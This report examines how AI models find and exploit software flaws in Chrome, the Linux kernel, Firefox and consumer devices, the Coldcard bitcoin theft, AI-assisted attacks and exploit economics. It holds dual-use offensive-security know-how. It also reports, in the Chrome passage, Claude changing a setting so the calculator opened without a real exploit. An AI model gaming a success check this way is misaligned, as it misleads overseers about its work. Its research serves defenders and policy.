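With enough money and human guidance, a public model could go further against the same engine. In *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026), a researcher at the security company Hacktron describes spending a week directing Claude Opus 4.6 against the copy of Chrome inside Discord, a desktop chat app. Many desktop apps contain their own copy of the browser and update it late, and Discord's was nine major versions old.

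The researcher had Claude read the public record of every fix since that version and pick a flaw to exploit. This used most of the tokens. Over 22 sessions, Claude tried 27 approaches that failed, and it couldn't exploit one flaw that the researcher knew how to exploit. The researcher eventually chose a flaw that Claude had looked at without realising it was one of the easier ones. No public exploit for it existed, and Claude needed a day to write one from the patch.

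That exploit gave only partial control, so the attack needed a second flaw. The researcher again chose it, from a published report in the Chrome project's bug tracker. After four days, the complete chain could open the computer's calculator, the traditional harmless proof that an attacker can run any program. An attacker would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver the chain to Discord's users.

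The project used 2.33 billion tokens and cost $2,283, not counting about 20 hours of the researcher's time. The researcher values that time at $200 an hour, or $4,000, which brings the total to $6,283. At $15 an hour, the rate used earlier for Pardee's time, the total would be $2,583, but few people who work for that rate could have done the researcher's part.

The researcher contributed more than they suggest when they call their part purely operational. They say they never taught Claude how to exploit anything, but they chose both flaws and had to recognise when Claude was guessing, repeating itself or cheating. At one point, for example, Claude changed a setting so that it could open the calculator without breaking in. When Claude got stuck on something the researcher didn't understand either, the researcher had to learn it first.

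The API bill was almost nine times Pardee's. Chrome's stronger defences explain some of the difference. The tablet's flaw also had public exploits for closely related devices, whereas for Chrome, Claude had to search through fixes from nine versions and start the first exploit from a patch.

### What it is worth to know where to look

Heelan (2025) gives a cleaner measure of how much harder it is for a model to find a flaw when it has more code to search. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, he tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could find a flaw he had already found by hand in the Linux kernel's file-sharing software. He told the model what type of flaw to look for and gave it about 3,300 lines of code, enough to understand the problem. The model found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs, but in only 1 of 100 when he gave it about 12,000 lines.

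The longer text also cost more to read, because each run used about 100,000 tokens instead of 27,000. On average, o3 read about 340,000 tokens per success with the narrow selection (27,000 / 0.08) and 10 million with the wide one (100,000 / 0.01), or 30 times as many. This ratio is imprecise because the wide selection led to only one success in 100 runs. But a CVE description or patch that leads an attacker to the right few thousand of the kernel's millions of lines clearly saves a lot of money.

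The attacker also has to recognise which reports are correct. With the narrow selection, o3 produced 8 correct reports and 28 false ones. Someone who knows from a patch what the flaw looks like can dismiss the false reports quickly.

Larger tests show the same pattern. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents given a program's source code could produce an input that triggers a known flaw, which is less than an exploit. Across 1,507 flaws, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% with the code alone and about 9% with a short description of the flaw as well. Adding the patch and the location of the crash raised its success rate much further.

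*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) gave newer models only the source code, with a budget of $10 and 90 minutes per task. They crashed the program in 9% to 30% of the 615 tasks, depending on the model and harness, but found and repaired the known flaw in only 2% to 8%. When they started with an input that triggered the flaw, they repaired it in 59% to 82% of tasks, so most of the difficulty was in finding it. The 2% to 8% understates an attacker's chances, because an attacker can use any serious flaw, including one that nobody has reported.

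### Recall, adaptation and discovery

A model can produce an exploit by recalling one from its training data, adapting one it finds online, or discovering the flaw and working out the method itself. The finished exploit may look the same in all three cases, and researchers have only imperfect ways of telling them apart.

To test a model without published help, researchers can cut off its internet access, as Xiao and colleagues did, but the model can still use whatever it remembers from training. They can also use flaws disclosed after the model's training data ends, but this works only if the agent can't look them up. In Fang's test, GPT-4 succeeded on 9 of the 11 flaws that were too recent for its training data, but it could have found exploits for them on the web, so the result did not settle the argument about the test.

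Wang and colleagues compared success rates on flaws from before and after each model's cutoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.9% on the older flaws and 12.5% on the newer ones, showing no sign of recall. GPT-4.1 scored 9.7% and 5.6%. They found no statistically significant difference for any of the four models and concluded that memory had little effect. However, GPT-4.1 had only eight successes on the newer flaws, too few to rule out a substantial effect. In the test without descriptions, though, it succeeded on 5 of 142 newer flaws, or 3.5%, the same rate as on the whole set.

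Wijayadi and colleagues recompiled the programs and removed names and labels that a model might recognise. In the runs they inspected, they saw no sign that the agents recalled particular flaws. But the programs were all open source, so the models may still have been trained on the original code and learned roughly how each program worked. They would not have that advantage with a television maker's private software, so even the test without the patched version was probably easier than attacking a closed device.

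Discovery depends on published knowledge too. While reading o3's reports, Heelan noticed one about a flaw he hadn't known about, a zero-day that became CVE-2025-37899. But he had told the model to look for that type of flaw, and it was similar to one he had found by hand in the same software. Learning from thousands of old flaws helps a model recognize a new one, as it helps a human expert.

### Flaws that nobody had published

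The best evidence that a model can find flaws without published details is a flaw that the software's developers didn't know about and then confirmed. Models have been finding such flaws for some time. In Wang and colleagues' study, agents found 34 zero-days in open-source projects, some by accident while trying to reproduce other flaws.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many as all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Experts have examined Firefox for decades, so at least some of the flaws the model found must have been hard to spot.

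Agents also no longer need a published example to turn a newly discovered flaw into an exploit. In Heelan's later experiment, agents wrote exploits for the QuickJS flaw, which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 had found, when nothing about it was public.

In all of these cases, the models had source code, which makers of consumer devices seldom publish in full. Codex also had source code when it obtained root on the older Samsung television. There is less evidence for closed devices. FirmHive found flaws in router firmware but didn't write exploits, and the webcam and lamp that Schlarp examined with Claude were poorly protected. No published case shows a model finding an unknown flaw in a well-protected, fully updated consumer device and using it to obtain root on a small budget. Current models may well be able to do this, and few people seem to have tried it and published the result.

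### Whether to publish less

If a patch or write-up makes an exploit so much cheaper, publishing one helps attackers more than it used to. Defenders once had weeks to install a fix. As Xiao and colleagues note, the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 published flaws. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in less than an hour. The fixes in that test had been visible in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before users received them.

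The Hacktron researcher therefore suggests that Chrome and other open-source projects might keep fixes private until users can install the corrected version. Developers used to be able to hide a security fix among thousands of harmless changes, but a model can read them all. The strongest argument for secrecy is that users can't protect themselves in the weeks before the corrected version is released, even if they know about the flaw. But secrecy would prevent outside programmers from checking the fix beforehand, and makers of apps and televisions that use Chrome's code would see it later, although many of them are already slow to adopt fixes.

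Keeping a flaw secret protects devices much less once the corrected version is out, because attackers can compare the old and new compiled programs. In the CyberBinGym test, a description of the flaw made no clear difference to an agent that could make this comparison. Owners can't read compiled programs, so if the maker leaves the flaw out of its notices, they may not learn that the update matters. Other companies that use the same component may not learn of it either. Google's bulletin for its Pixel phones omitted the Mali flaw while Amazon's tablets still had it.

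Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request, as did Zhu and colleagues. Rohlf argues that defenders should assume attackers already have similar tools, so withholding the details mostly deprives defenders of information they need. Fang's agent was only 91 lines of code, which a competent programmer could have replaced quickly, so the secrecy probably didn't delay attackers much. But it did prevent others from checking whether the agent had copied public exploits, so defenders couldn't tell whether to worry about GPT-4's own abilities or about what it could look up.

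Whether to publish working exploits is harder to judge. They give attackers the most help, and most owners have no use for them. But researchers need them to test whether a particular product is vulnerable, and Pardee benefited from earlier publications when he wanted control of his own tablet. A reasonable compromise is to announce the flaw and the affected products immediately and hold back the exploit until most people have had time to update. Project Zero's early notices already take a similar approach.

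This compromise works badly for devices whose makers take years to release fixes or have stopped releasing them. The exploit would have to stay private indefinitely, and an attacker with a model might write another one anyway. The owner of such a device can still unplug it or move it to a separate network, but only if someone has told them it is vulnerable.

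## Real attacks on consumer devices and the evidence that AI was used

In late July 2026, thieves began stealing bitcoin from owners of the Coldcard, a small offline device for keeping bitcoin safe. The device's source code had been public for years, but nobody had published the flaw they used. The maker, the Canadian company Coinkite, assumed almost immediately that someone had found the flaw with AI, but four months later there was still no public evidence of this.

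Pardee and the other owners said which AI models they used because they wanted people to know what they had done. Thieves have no such reason, so the evidence that AI was used in real attacks is mostly indirect.

### How the Coldcard came to make guessable keys

Whoever knows a bitcoin address's private key, a long secret number, can spend the bitcoin there. A Coldcard calculates its owner's keys from a seed phrase, a list of 12 or 24 words that it picks at random. The device works without an internet connection, so a thief can't reach the keys online, but a thief who guesses the phrase can calculate the keys without the device.

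Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) traces the flaw to March 2021, when the company replaced some of its cryptographic code. The seed phrase was supposed to come from a hardware component in the Coldcard that produces unpredictable numbers. After the change, it came from a much more predictable software generator in code Coinkite had adopted from another project. The developers thought they had switched this generator off, but the setting did not do what they expected. Nothing crashed, and the phrases still looked random.

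Cryptographers measure unpredictability in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Coinkite had aimed for 128 bits, or about 3 × 10^38 possible phrases, far too many for anyone to search. It estimates that the older Mk2 and Mk3 models provided only about 40 bits, or 1.1 trillion possibilities, few enough for a computer to search. It estimates 72 bits for the newer Mk4, Mk5 and Q models, which is over four billion times as many possibilities as the older models provided.

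The second estimate may be too optimistic. Rob Hamilton, who runs the bitcoin custody and insurance company AnchorWatch, said on a Bitcoin Optech podcast (2026) that the newer models might provide as little as 40 to 50 bits. Engineers at the payments company Block analysed the flaw independently and put the upper limits close to Coinkite's figures. However, Block's *Predictable RNG fallback and 32 bit reseed in Coldcard firmware* warns that the practical cost of an attack depends on what the attacker knows about the device, and Block did not test a complete attack.

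The record of all bitcoin payments is public, so the thieves could generate candidate phrases on their own computers and check which ones led to addresses that held money. They needed none of the three kinds of access that matter for a tablet or television: touching the device, joining its owner's network or sending it something.

This also meant an update could not protect existing savings. Coinkite released corrected firmware on 31 July, but owners with a weak phrase had to generate a new one and move their money. Owners who had added at least 50 private dice rolls when creating the phrase were safe from this flaw, and a strong extra passphrase gave some protection.

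### What the thieves took

The first wave lasted 41 minutes, on the evening of 29 July in North America. WuBlockchain, in *Coldcard's Five-Year Vulnerability*, reports that it emptied 1,195 addresses of about 1,083 bitcoin, then worth $70.2 million. Further waves followed, and the estimates changed quickly:

| Reported | Bitcoin | Addresses | Value at the time | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
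| 30 July | about 594 | about 500 | $38 million | Part of the first wave |
| 1 August | 1,367 | 4,585 | $88.6 million | Three suspected waves |
| 3 August | about 1,816 | over 5,200 | nearly $116 million | The same three and a suspected fourth |
| 4 August | 1,596 | 7,300 | not stated | Three waves, after a recount |
| 4 August | up to 2,055 | not stated | about $130 million | The recount and an unconfirmed fourth wave |
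| 24 November | 1,779 | over 8,600 | not stated | Latest published count |

All the estimates except the first come from Galaxy Research, which analyses cryptocurrency markets. *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026) gives the dollar value for 3 August. *Bitcoin losses from Coldcard hack could swell to $130 million* (2026), from The Block, a news site unconnected with the payments company, gives the estimates for 4 August. CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026) gives the November count. At the price implied by the first wave's figures, 1,779 bitcoin would have been worth about $115 million.

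The count rose and fell because Galaxy was looking for transactions that resembled each other and could not check who owned each address. A theft looks much like an owner moving money to safety. Galaxy removed 89 addresses holding about 21 bitcoin from its estimate for the fourth wave because they needed more than one signature, which did not fit the pattern. Hamilton had also heard from sources he considered reliable that well-meaning hackers were taking some of the money to protect it. The count may therefore include some bitcoin that nobody stole and miss thefts that followed a different pattern.

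By 18 November, Coinkite had linked reports of losses to 242 customer accounts, about 0.2% of its estimated users. The company says the true number is probably higher. One owner can have many addresses, which may partly explain the difference between 242 accounts and 8,600 addresses. Many victims also presumably never contacted the company.

The highest figure is from a proposed class action in Ontario, which alleges thefts of more than $140 million, according to Whale Alert's *Coinkite faces class action over Coldcard wallet flaw* (2026). That would be about 2,160 bitcoin at the late-July price, more than Galaxy has ever counted. Galaxy's November count seems the better estimate, since Galaxy had had almost four months to correct it.

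### Whether a model found the flaw

Coinkite suspected AI use because its code was public. While the thefts were still happening, the company wrote that "we have to assume that someone used AI" to review old versions of the firmware. It also wrote that AI had "only helped the bad guys", which treats the assumption as a fact. Bitcoin Magazine's *Coinkite releases fixed firmware after Coldcard bug* reported that industry experts believed AI was used, but neither that belief nor Coinkite's statements are evidence about the thieves.

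Hamilton suspects Kimi K3, the model that later started the work on Pardee's tablet, but says he has no proof. Moonshot made its weights public on Monday 27 July, and the thefts began on Wednesday evening. The timing is suggestive, but a thief who started on Monday would have had only about two days to find the flaw, write the search software, run it and prepare the transfers. The timing could also be a coincidence, since the flaw had existed for five years and almost any week in 2026 came soon after the release of some capable model.

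Several people then tested whether models could find the flaw, with contradictory results:

- A Reddit user reported that Claude Code found it in about eight minutes and GLM-5.2 in about 20, the latter without internet access.
- Hamilton said that Kimi K3 found it immediately, OpenAI's Codex needed careful prompting, and Anthropic's system switched him to a weaker model that was little help.
- Coinkite said that Kimi K3, Claude Fable and Codex 5.6 all missed it.

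The Reddit tests are the best known and the hardest to assess. WuBlockchain notes that nobody has reproduced them, and that the user did not fully disclose which version of the code the models read or how the models were set up. AISI had already tested GLM-5.2 by July, so the model almost certainly did not learn about the flaw from the news. But the user knew what the flaw was, and could have helped the models by choosing which code to provide or by picking out the right report among several wrong ones.

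Hamilton's results have the same weakness. He says that he and others went straight to the code that generates random numbers because the pattern of thefts pointed there. In Heelan's test, o3 found a flaw far more often when it had less code to read, which suggests how much narrowing the search can help.

The choice of code given to the model could also explain why Coinkite's tests failed. Coinkite's *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation* places the error at the boundary between two components from outside the main program. A model given only the main program could not have found the error, while a model given everything would have had much more code to search. Neither Coinkite nor Hamilton gives enough detail to explain why they got opposite results with Kimi K3.

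Both also have an interest in the answer. If the best models can't find the flaw, Coinkite looks less careless for having missed it. Hamilton's company sells another way of keeping bitcoin safe. This doesn't suggest that either is lying, but it makes the records of their tests worth seeing.

Coinkite had also used AI to review its code in the weeks before the theft and hadn't found the flaw, but the thief could still have found it with AI. If a model had a 5% chance of finding the flaw each time it read the code, a single review would very probably miss it, but a thief who ran the same model dozens of times would probably find it.

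According to CoinLab, Coinkite's November postmortem lists at least 15 independent reviews between 2021 and 2026 that also missed the flaw, one of which used an AI tool. This makes it less likely that someone found the flaw by hand, but not very unlikely, because not all the reviewers were looking at this part of the code and a thief stood to gain tens of millions of dollars by following one promising suspicion to the end.

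Models also seem to have found many flaws in similar software soon afterwards. By 4 August, volunteers had used models to scan at least 150 bitcoin projects, and one of the organisers claimed they were finding about one critical flaw per person per hour. The projects' developers had had little time to confirm the reports, but if even a small share of the reports are correct, a model could quite plausibly have found the Coldcard flaw.

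### The first thieves and the later ones

The case for AI involvement is stronger for the later waves than for the first. The flaw was a zero-day when the first thieves struck, so they had to find it themselves or learn of it from someone who had. Block published a technical explanation on 30 July. The third wave began around midday on 31 July and the fourth on 3 August, so the people behind them could have started from that explanation.

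Galaxy found that the money stolen in the third wave moved differently from that in the first two. The first thief may have changed tools, or somebody else may have read the explanation and built their own attack, which would have been much easier with an AI model's help. Bitcoin Optech (2026) reports that several developers reproduced the attack with the help of leading AI models immediately after the flaw became public. So it seems likely that at least one of the thieves used a model for something, even if a person found the flaw.

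There is still no direct evidence that the attackers used AI. In early August, WuBlockchain found no public record of their tools, prompts or use of any model. The attackers paid the same transaction fee rate throughout the first wave, which suggests automation, but ordinary scripts have sent payments in batches for years. According to CoinLab, Coinkite's postmortem still describes the thieves and how they found the flaw as unknown, and offers no evidence that they used AI.

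*Coldcard Bitcoin Thief Likely Used Top Blockchain Services Provider* (DiSalvo, 2026) reports that the operator of the first wave looked up victims' addresses through a paid account at a well-known company, and that the authorities know about it. The account could help identify the thief. If police then seized the thief's computers, they might find out how the thief discovered the flaw.

### What Anthropic saw in its own records

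An AI company can know much more about an attack than the victims do, because it may have a record of the attacker's requests to the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, Claude carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. None of these cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

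Most of the victims were organisations, including ministries, an airline, software companies and a technology provider that lost more than a terabyte of data. But three of the attacks also reached, or may have reached, consumers' devices.

In one case reported by Anthropic, Russian-speaking spies broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels. They used this access to redirect guests and try to infect their computers and phones, and were particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine. Claude helped build and run much of the wider operation. The spies' tools included an exploit chain for iPhones, but Anthropic does not say that Claude discovered the flaws it exploited.

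The same group watched victims' live cameras by exploiting some camera streaming services that did not properly check who was requesting a video. In a third case, criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, broke into an energy company and claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. The account includes no mention of them changing anyone's charger.

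In each case, the attackers went through a company that served the device's owner. Azdoufal got access to other people's DJI vacuums in much the same way. Rooting a single camera or vacuum takes work on that device, but a flaw in the company's servers can expose thousands of devices at once. An owner with an updated camera and a good password would still have been vulnerable.

Another case is closer to the work of FirmHive and Geissler. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them university students, used Claude to examine the firmware of network and security appliances. Agents looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies of the products in a laboratory. In one month, one part of this programme produced more than a dozen possible zero-days. The group also had working exploits for several families of appliances and tried to break into such appliances at government organisations.

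These were products for organisations, and Anthropic does not report that the group examined home routers. The case still shows that attackers are already using agents on firmware. The students were not complete beginners, since one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic gives no cost for the programme and does not say how many of the possible zero-days were real.

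Anthropic's report can't show how common such attacks are. Anthropic describes the cases as its most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. The company also sees only what people do with Claude, so an attacker who runs Kimi K3 on rented hardware would not appear in its records.

### Warnings from governments

Three official reports from the autumn of 2026 suggest that attacks with AI are increasing, but they appear to be mainly about organisations.

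On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the agency attributed the rise to attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they were not a new kind of attack. The agency thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

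Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate rose about eightfold. The reports come from organisations that hold personal data, not from owners of consumer devices such as webcams or routers. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the number of reports does not establish this. One attack on a supplier can lead many of its customers to report a breach, so attacks may have increased less than reports.

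The FBI's 5 December warning concerns critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water systems. Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that campaigns using AI had targeted such infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

All of these attacks may harm households, for instance if a company loses their data or the power fails, but they are poor evidence of how often criminals use AI to take over a television or router. Attacks on companies usually start with different weaknesses. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions, for example, began with stolen login details.

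### Botnets that needed no model

For years, criminals have used mostly simple methods to take over large numbers of consumer devices, usually to build botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines that they control as a group. They use botnets to flood websites with traffic, or rent them to people who want to hide the source of their own traffic.

The Mirai botnet of 2016 spread through cameras, routers and video recorders by trying about 60 common factory usernames and passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) put its peak at about 600,000 devices. The attack didn't need a language model, and none available at the time could have helped. Later versions also exploited published flaws in particular routers and cameras, many of which were unpatched.

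More recent botnets have grown larger by similar means. In June 2025 the FBI warned about BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of millions of cheap TV boxes, projectors and other devices. Some came with malware installed, and others got it from apps they downloaded during setup. In January 2026 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that a botnet called Kimwolf had infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes. Many of them had shipped with Android's debugging interface open to anyone on the same network.

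Unlike Pardee's tablet, these TV boxes did not require the owner to switch on the interface or approve the computer, so the attackers could get in without an exploit. An AI model that can write a difficult exploit gives an attacker little advantage against a device like this.

None of the published accounts of these botnets seems to credit an AI model with an important part in spreading them. Their operators may have used one to write or translate code, as many programmers do, without anyone noticing. Anthropic lists mass scanning and exploitation of internet-facing devices among the kinds of crime that AI has made faster, but it gives no figures for household devices, and none of its detailed cases is a botnet of routers or TV boxes.

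### Why victims can rarely tell

An AI model leaves almost no trace on a hacked device because it runs on the attacker's computer or a provider's servers, and the device receives only the resulting commands. Those commands look the same whether they came from a person, a script or an agent. The Coldcard owners had even less to examine because the thieves sent nothing to their devices, and the only sign of the theft was a payment in a public record.

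An attack's speed is poor evidence that AI was used, because scripts are fast too. Investigators could once often guess from an attack's sophistication that a government or a large criminal group was behind it, but Anthropic says this no longer works, since a lone attacker with a model can do what once took a team. Still, a sophisticated exploit from a lone attacker doesn't prove that the attacker used AI, because some people have always been able to write such exploits alone.

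Evidence is even harder to find on consumer devices. A company may keep months of network records and can hire specialists to read them, but most cameras and TV boxes keep few records or none that the owner can see. Mirai existed only in a device's temporary memory, so an owner who restarted a camera to fix a frozen picture would have unknowingly erased the malware and the evidence with it.

The provider's records can be misleading too. One politically motivated attacker worked for a month entirely with stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer, and mixed its requests with the real owners' traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In both cases the records would at first have pointed to an innocent customer. Another group sold what it called cheap access to Claude but secretly passed requests to a different model,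 so even its customers could be wrong about which AI was answering.

An attacker who uses an open-weight model may leave no records with a provider. If they run the model on their own hardware, the only evidence of its use is on that hardware, and investigators have to find the attacker to get it.

For these reasons, the lack of evidence in the Coldcard case should change people's opinions very little. Suppose someone initially saw a 50% chance that the thieves had used AI to find the flaw, and thought that only one in ten such uses would become public within four months. After four months with no evidence, their estimate should fall to about 47% (0.45 / 0.95). Someone who started at 20% should end at about 18%. Both starting points are guesses, and nothing published since August gives a strong reason to prefer one to the other.

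Lists of incidents don't reliably show whether attackers used AI either. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws requires evidence of an attack, but not of how the attacker wrote the exploit. In an OECD database of AI incidents, *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft*, an entry written by software, covers the Coldcard theft because Coinkite's AI review missed the flaw. It would be a mistake to count such entries as attacks carried out with AI.

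## How cheap exploits change the costs of attackers and defenders

Botnet operators have succeeded without AI because factory passwords and open debugging interfaces cost almost nothing to use. Cheap exploits matter more for devices that criminals have ignored because breaking into them cost more than it would earn.

### Why obscure products become worth attacking

Carlini and colleagues made this argument in a May 2025 paper on monetizing exploits. For a criminal who only wants money, they calculate the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit.

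The cost of developing an exploit depends much more on the product than on how many people own it. An attacker has to work out how a program functions before finding a flaw in it, whether it has a thousand users or a million. Popular software is usually better tested and so harder to break, but an exploit for an application with ten million users doesn't cost a thousand times as much as one for an application with 10,000. Criminals therefore tend to earn more from popular products. Security researchers prefer them too, since they bring larger rewards and more recognition, so simple flaws in obscure products can survive for years.

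The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, to see whether a model could find such flaws cheaply. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of which were severe. The model's work cost $270 ($90 per severe flaw), almost the same as Pardee's bill.

Even so, they concluded that such attacks were not yet profitable. The three extensions had fewer than 3,000 users between them, and the model could not turn the flaws into exploits. Companies with millions of users also paid only $501 on average for reports of the same type of flaw. Writing exploits is less of an obstacle now that agents can do it for some programs, as Heelan's QuickJS experiment showed.

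The researchers also reported the flaws to the extensions' developers. One replied and fixed the problem, and the others never answered. The sample is small, but it suggests that the makers of products exposed by cheap exploits are also the least likely to respond.

A model could also raise the profit per victim. Criminals usually treat all hijacked devices alike because studying each one takes too much work. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a model could check whether a device has a camera or microphone and then look for anything worth money. They tested part of this idea on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified an employee who was having an affair, information a criminal could use for blackmail. Processing all the emails with that model would have cost several thousand dollars, or at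 least $20 per employee. A criminal who earns cents per device could not afford that, but it is a small expense for one who expects a large payment from a few victims.

### How many devices an attacker needs

The formula leaves out the cost of delivering the exploit and the risk of getting caught. With both included, an attack pays if

N × (v − d) > C + L

Here N is the number of devices the attacker can reach and take over, v is the income per device, d is the delivery cost per device, and C is the cost of developing the exploit. L is the expected legal cost, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost to the attacker.

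A hypothetical criminal might earn $0.50 from each hacked device, perhaps by renting it to people who want to hide the source of their internet traffic. Ignoring delivery and legal costs, the criminal would have to hack 40,000 devices to recover the cost of developing a $20,000 exploit, but only 532 for a $266 exploit. Attacking a discontinued baby monitor with 5,000 remaining owners would lose money with the $20,000 exploit but could be profitable with the $266 one.

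The other costs change this result considerably. Suppose the criminal has a 1% chance of a punishment that they would pay $100,000 to avoid, so L is $1,000, and that delivery costs 10 cents per device:

| Costs included | Devices needed, $266 exploit | Devices needed, $20,000 exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 532 | 40,000 |
| Development and legal risk | 2,532 | 42,000 |
| Development, legal risk and delivery | 3,165 | 52,500 |

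With legal risk included, the cheap exploit still needs far fewer devices, but the ratio falls from 75 to 17. Legal risk adds little to the cost of the expensive attack, but for the cheap one it costs almost four times as much as the exploit. Making the exploit free would only lower the last figure in the cheap column from 3,165 to 2,500. When development is this cheap, police and better network defences can do more to discourage attackers than anything that makes exploits harder to write. A criminal in a country that doesn't prosecute such crimes faces much less legal risk.

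The $266 also understates the development cost because it excludes failed projects, Pardee's time and whatever a criminal would need to reach strangers' tablets without a cable. If only one attempt in five worked, each success would cost $1,330, and the criminal would need 2,660 devices to recover that.

An attacker can reach only a small share of the devices sold. Suppose a company sold 50,000 cameras, 40% are still in use without a fix, and the attacker can reach 5% of those. The attacker would earn $500 from these 1,000 cameras. After paying $266 for the exploit, the attacker would have $234 left, which is less than the expected legal cost.

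The income per device can also change. If cheap exploits let many criminals hijack devices, the price of renting one should fall. These criminals would also compete with existing botnets such as Kimwolf. The example therefore shows only that obscurity protects products less than it used to, not that obscure products will face a wave of attacks.

Attackers who want one particular device weigh cost and access differently. A person who wants to spy on a former partner may be willing to pay $266 but not $20,000, and may have had physical access to the partner's tablet. An exploit that needs a cable could therefore be enough for a stalker, even though it is nearly useless to a distant criminal.

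### Why phone exploits still cost millions

Companies still offer very large sums for exploits that work on current phones. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* lists the prices that Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, advertises for secret exploits. It compares them with the prizes at Pwn2Own, a contest TrendAI runs, where researchers must report the flaws to the products' makers.

| Target | Crowdfense's offer | Pwn2Own prize |
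|---|---|---|
| Phone, complete takeover | $5–7 million | $150,000–250,000 |
| Home router | $50,000 | $3,000–25,000 |
| Smart speaker | No price given | $5,000–20,000 |
| Printer | No price given | $3,000–20,000 |
| Security camera | No price given | $3,000–5,000 |

The prices in the middle column date from 2024 and were still on Crowdfense's list in early 2026. They are offers, not records of sales. The phone exploits must work without any action by the victim, and the router exploits must work over a network, so neither kind is comparable to the exploit on Pardee's tablet.

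An attacker earning $0.50 per device would have to compromise 14 million phones to recover the cost of a $7 million exploit. Crowdfense's customers are institutions that can profit from hacking far fewer. An intelligence agency that used the exploit to watch 100 people would pay $70,000 per person. A home router's owner is rarely worth that much to anyone. This and routers' weaker defences help to explain why router exploits are so much cheaper.

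Apple also pays up to $2 million to researchers who report the most serious exploit chains. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that bonuses can raise this to more than $5 million. The average researcher has received far less, roughly $44,000, based on the more than $35 million Apple has paid to over 800 researchers since 2020.

People in the industry disagree about what AI will do to these prices. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post from April 2026, predicts that exploits will become a cheap commodity, destroying the market for them. Vlcek, in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, argues that prices show the opposite. The highest offer rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019, and is now $7 million to $9 million. In his view, models have made easy flaws nearly worthless because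 everyone can find them, while flaws that only one party can find have become more valuable.

Vlcek's company sells a tool for finding flaws, so he benefits if people think that ordinary models aren't enough. Phones may also have become harder to break into, which could explain the rising prices even if AI had made exploit writers more productive. The prices are good evidence that phone exploits remain scarce, but they can't show how much scarcer exploits would be without AI.

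d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, takes a position between these two. She runs Margin Research, a company in the exploit business, and uses "half-day" for a secret flaw in software that AI models are examining so intensively that somebody else will probably find it soon. It is worth as much as any zero-day at first, but its owner has to use it quickly.

There is some evidence that people find the same flaws. Four teams attacked the coding tool Claude Code at Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, and the organisers judged that two entries used flaws they had already seen in the competition, according to TrendAI's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026). Every contestant the author asked had used a language model somewhere in their work, though not necessarily to find those flaws.

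When someone else discovers the same flaw, it stops being useful to attackers only if the discovery leads to a fix that people install. d'Antoine notes that even a published flaw can remain useful to attackers if the maker never fixes it. An exploit for a current phone may therefore stop working within weeks, while one for a television that gets no updates can keep working until the owner throws the television away.

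### What the same models do for makers

A manufacturer can run the same models on its own products before it sells them. Its advantages over an attacker are that it has the source code and knows how the parts are supposed to work together. Apple's iOS 26.6 update fixed almost 90 vulnerabilities, and MacRumors reports that Apple credited Claude and OpenAI's Codex Security with finding some of them. Mozilla found 271 flaws in Firefox with Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026).

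Fixing a flaw costs a maker more than finding it. The FirmHive test found about 1,280 real flaws in 49 router images, or about 26 per image. At the invented rates used earlier, the tokens and a specialist's checks would cost about $930 per image. If an engineer who charges $50 an hour needs two eight-hour days to build and test each fix, the 26 fixes would cost $20,800, more than 20 times as much as finding the flaws.

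All this work would cost a company about 2 cents per router if it sold a million of them, and $2.17 per router if it sold 10,000. The maker's costs, like the attacker's, depend mostly on the product and hardly on the number of owners. But the attacker needs only one of the 26 flaws. Cheap exploits therefore most threaten products that sell in small numbers, which also have the fewest sales over which to spread the cost of fixes.

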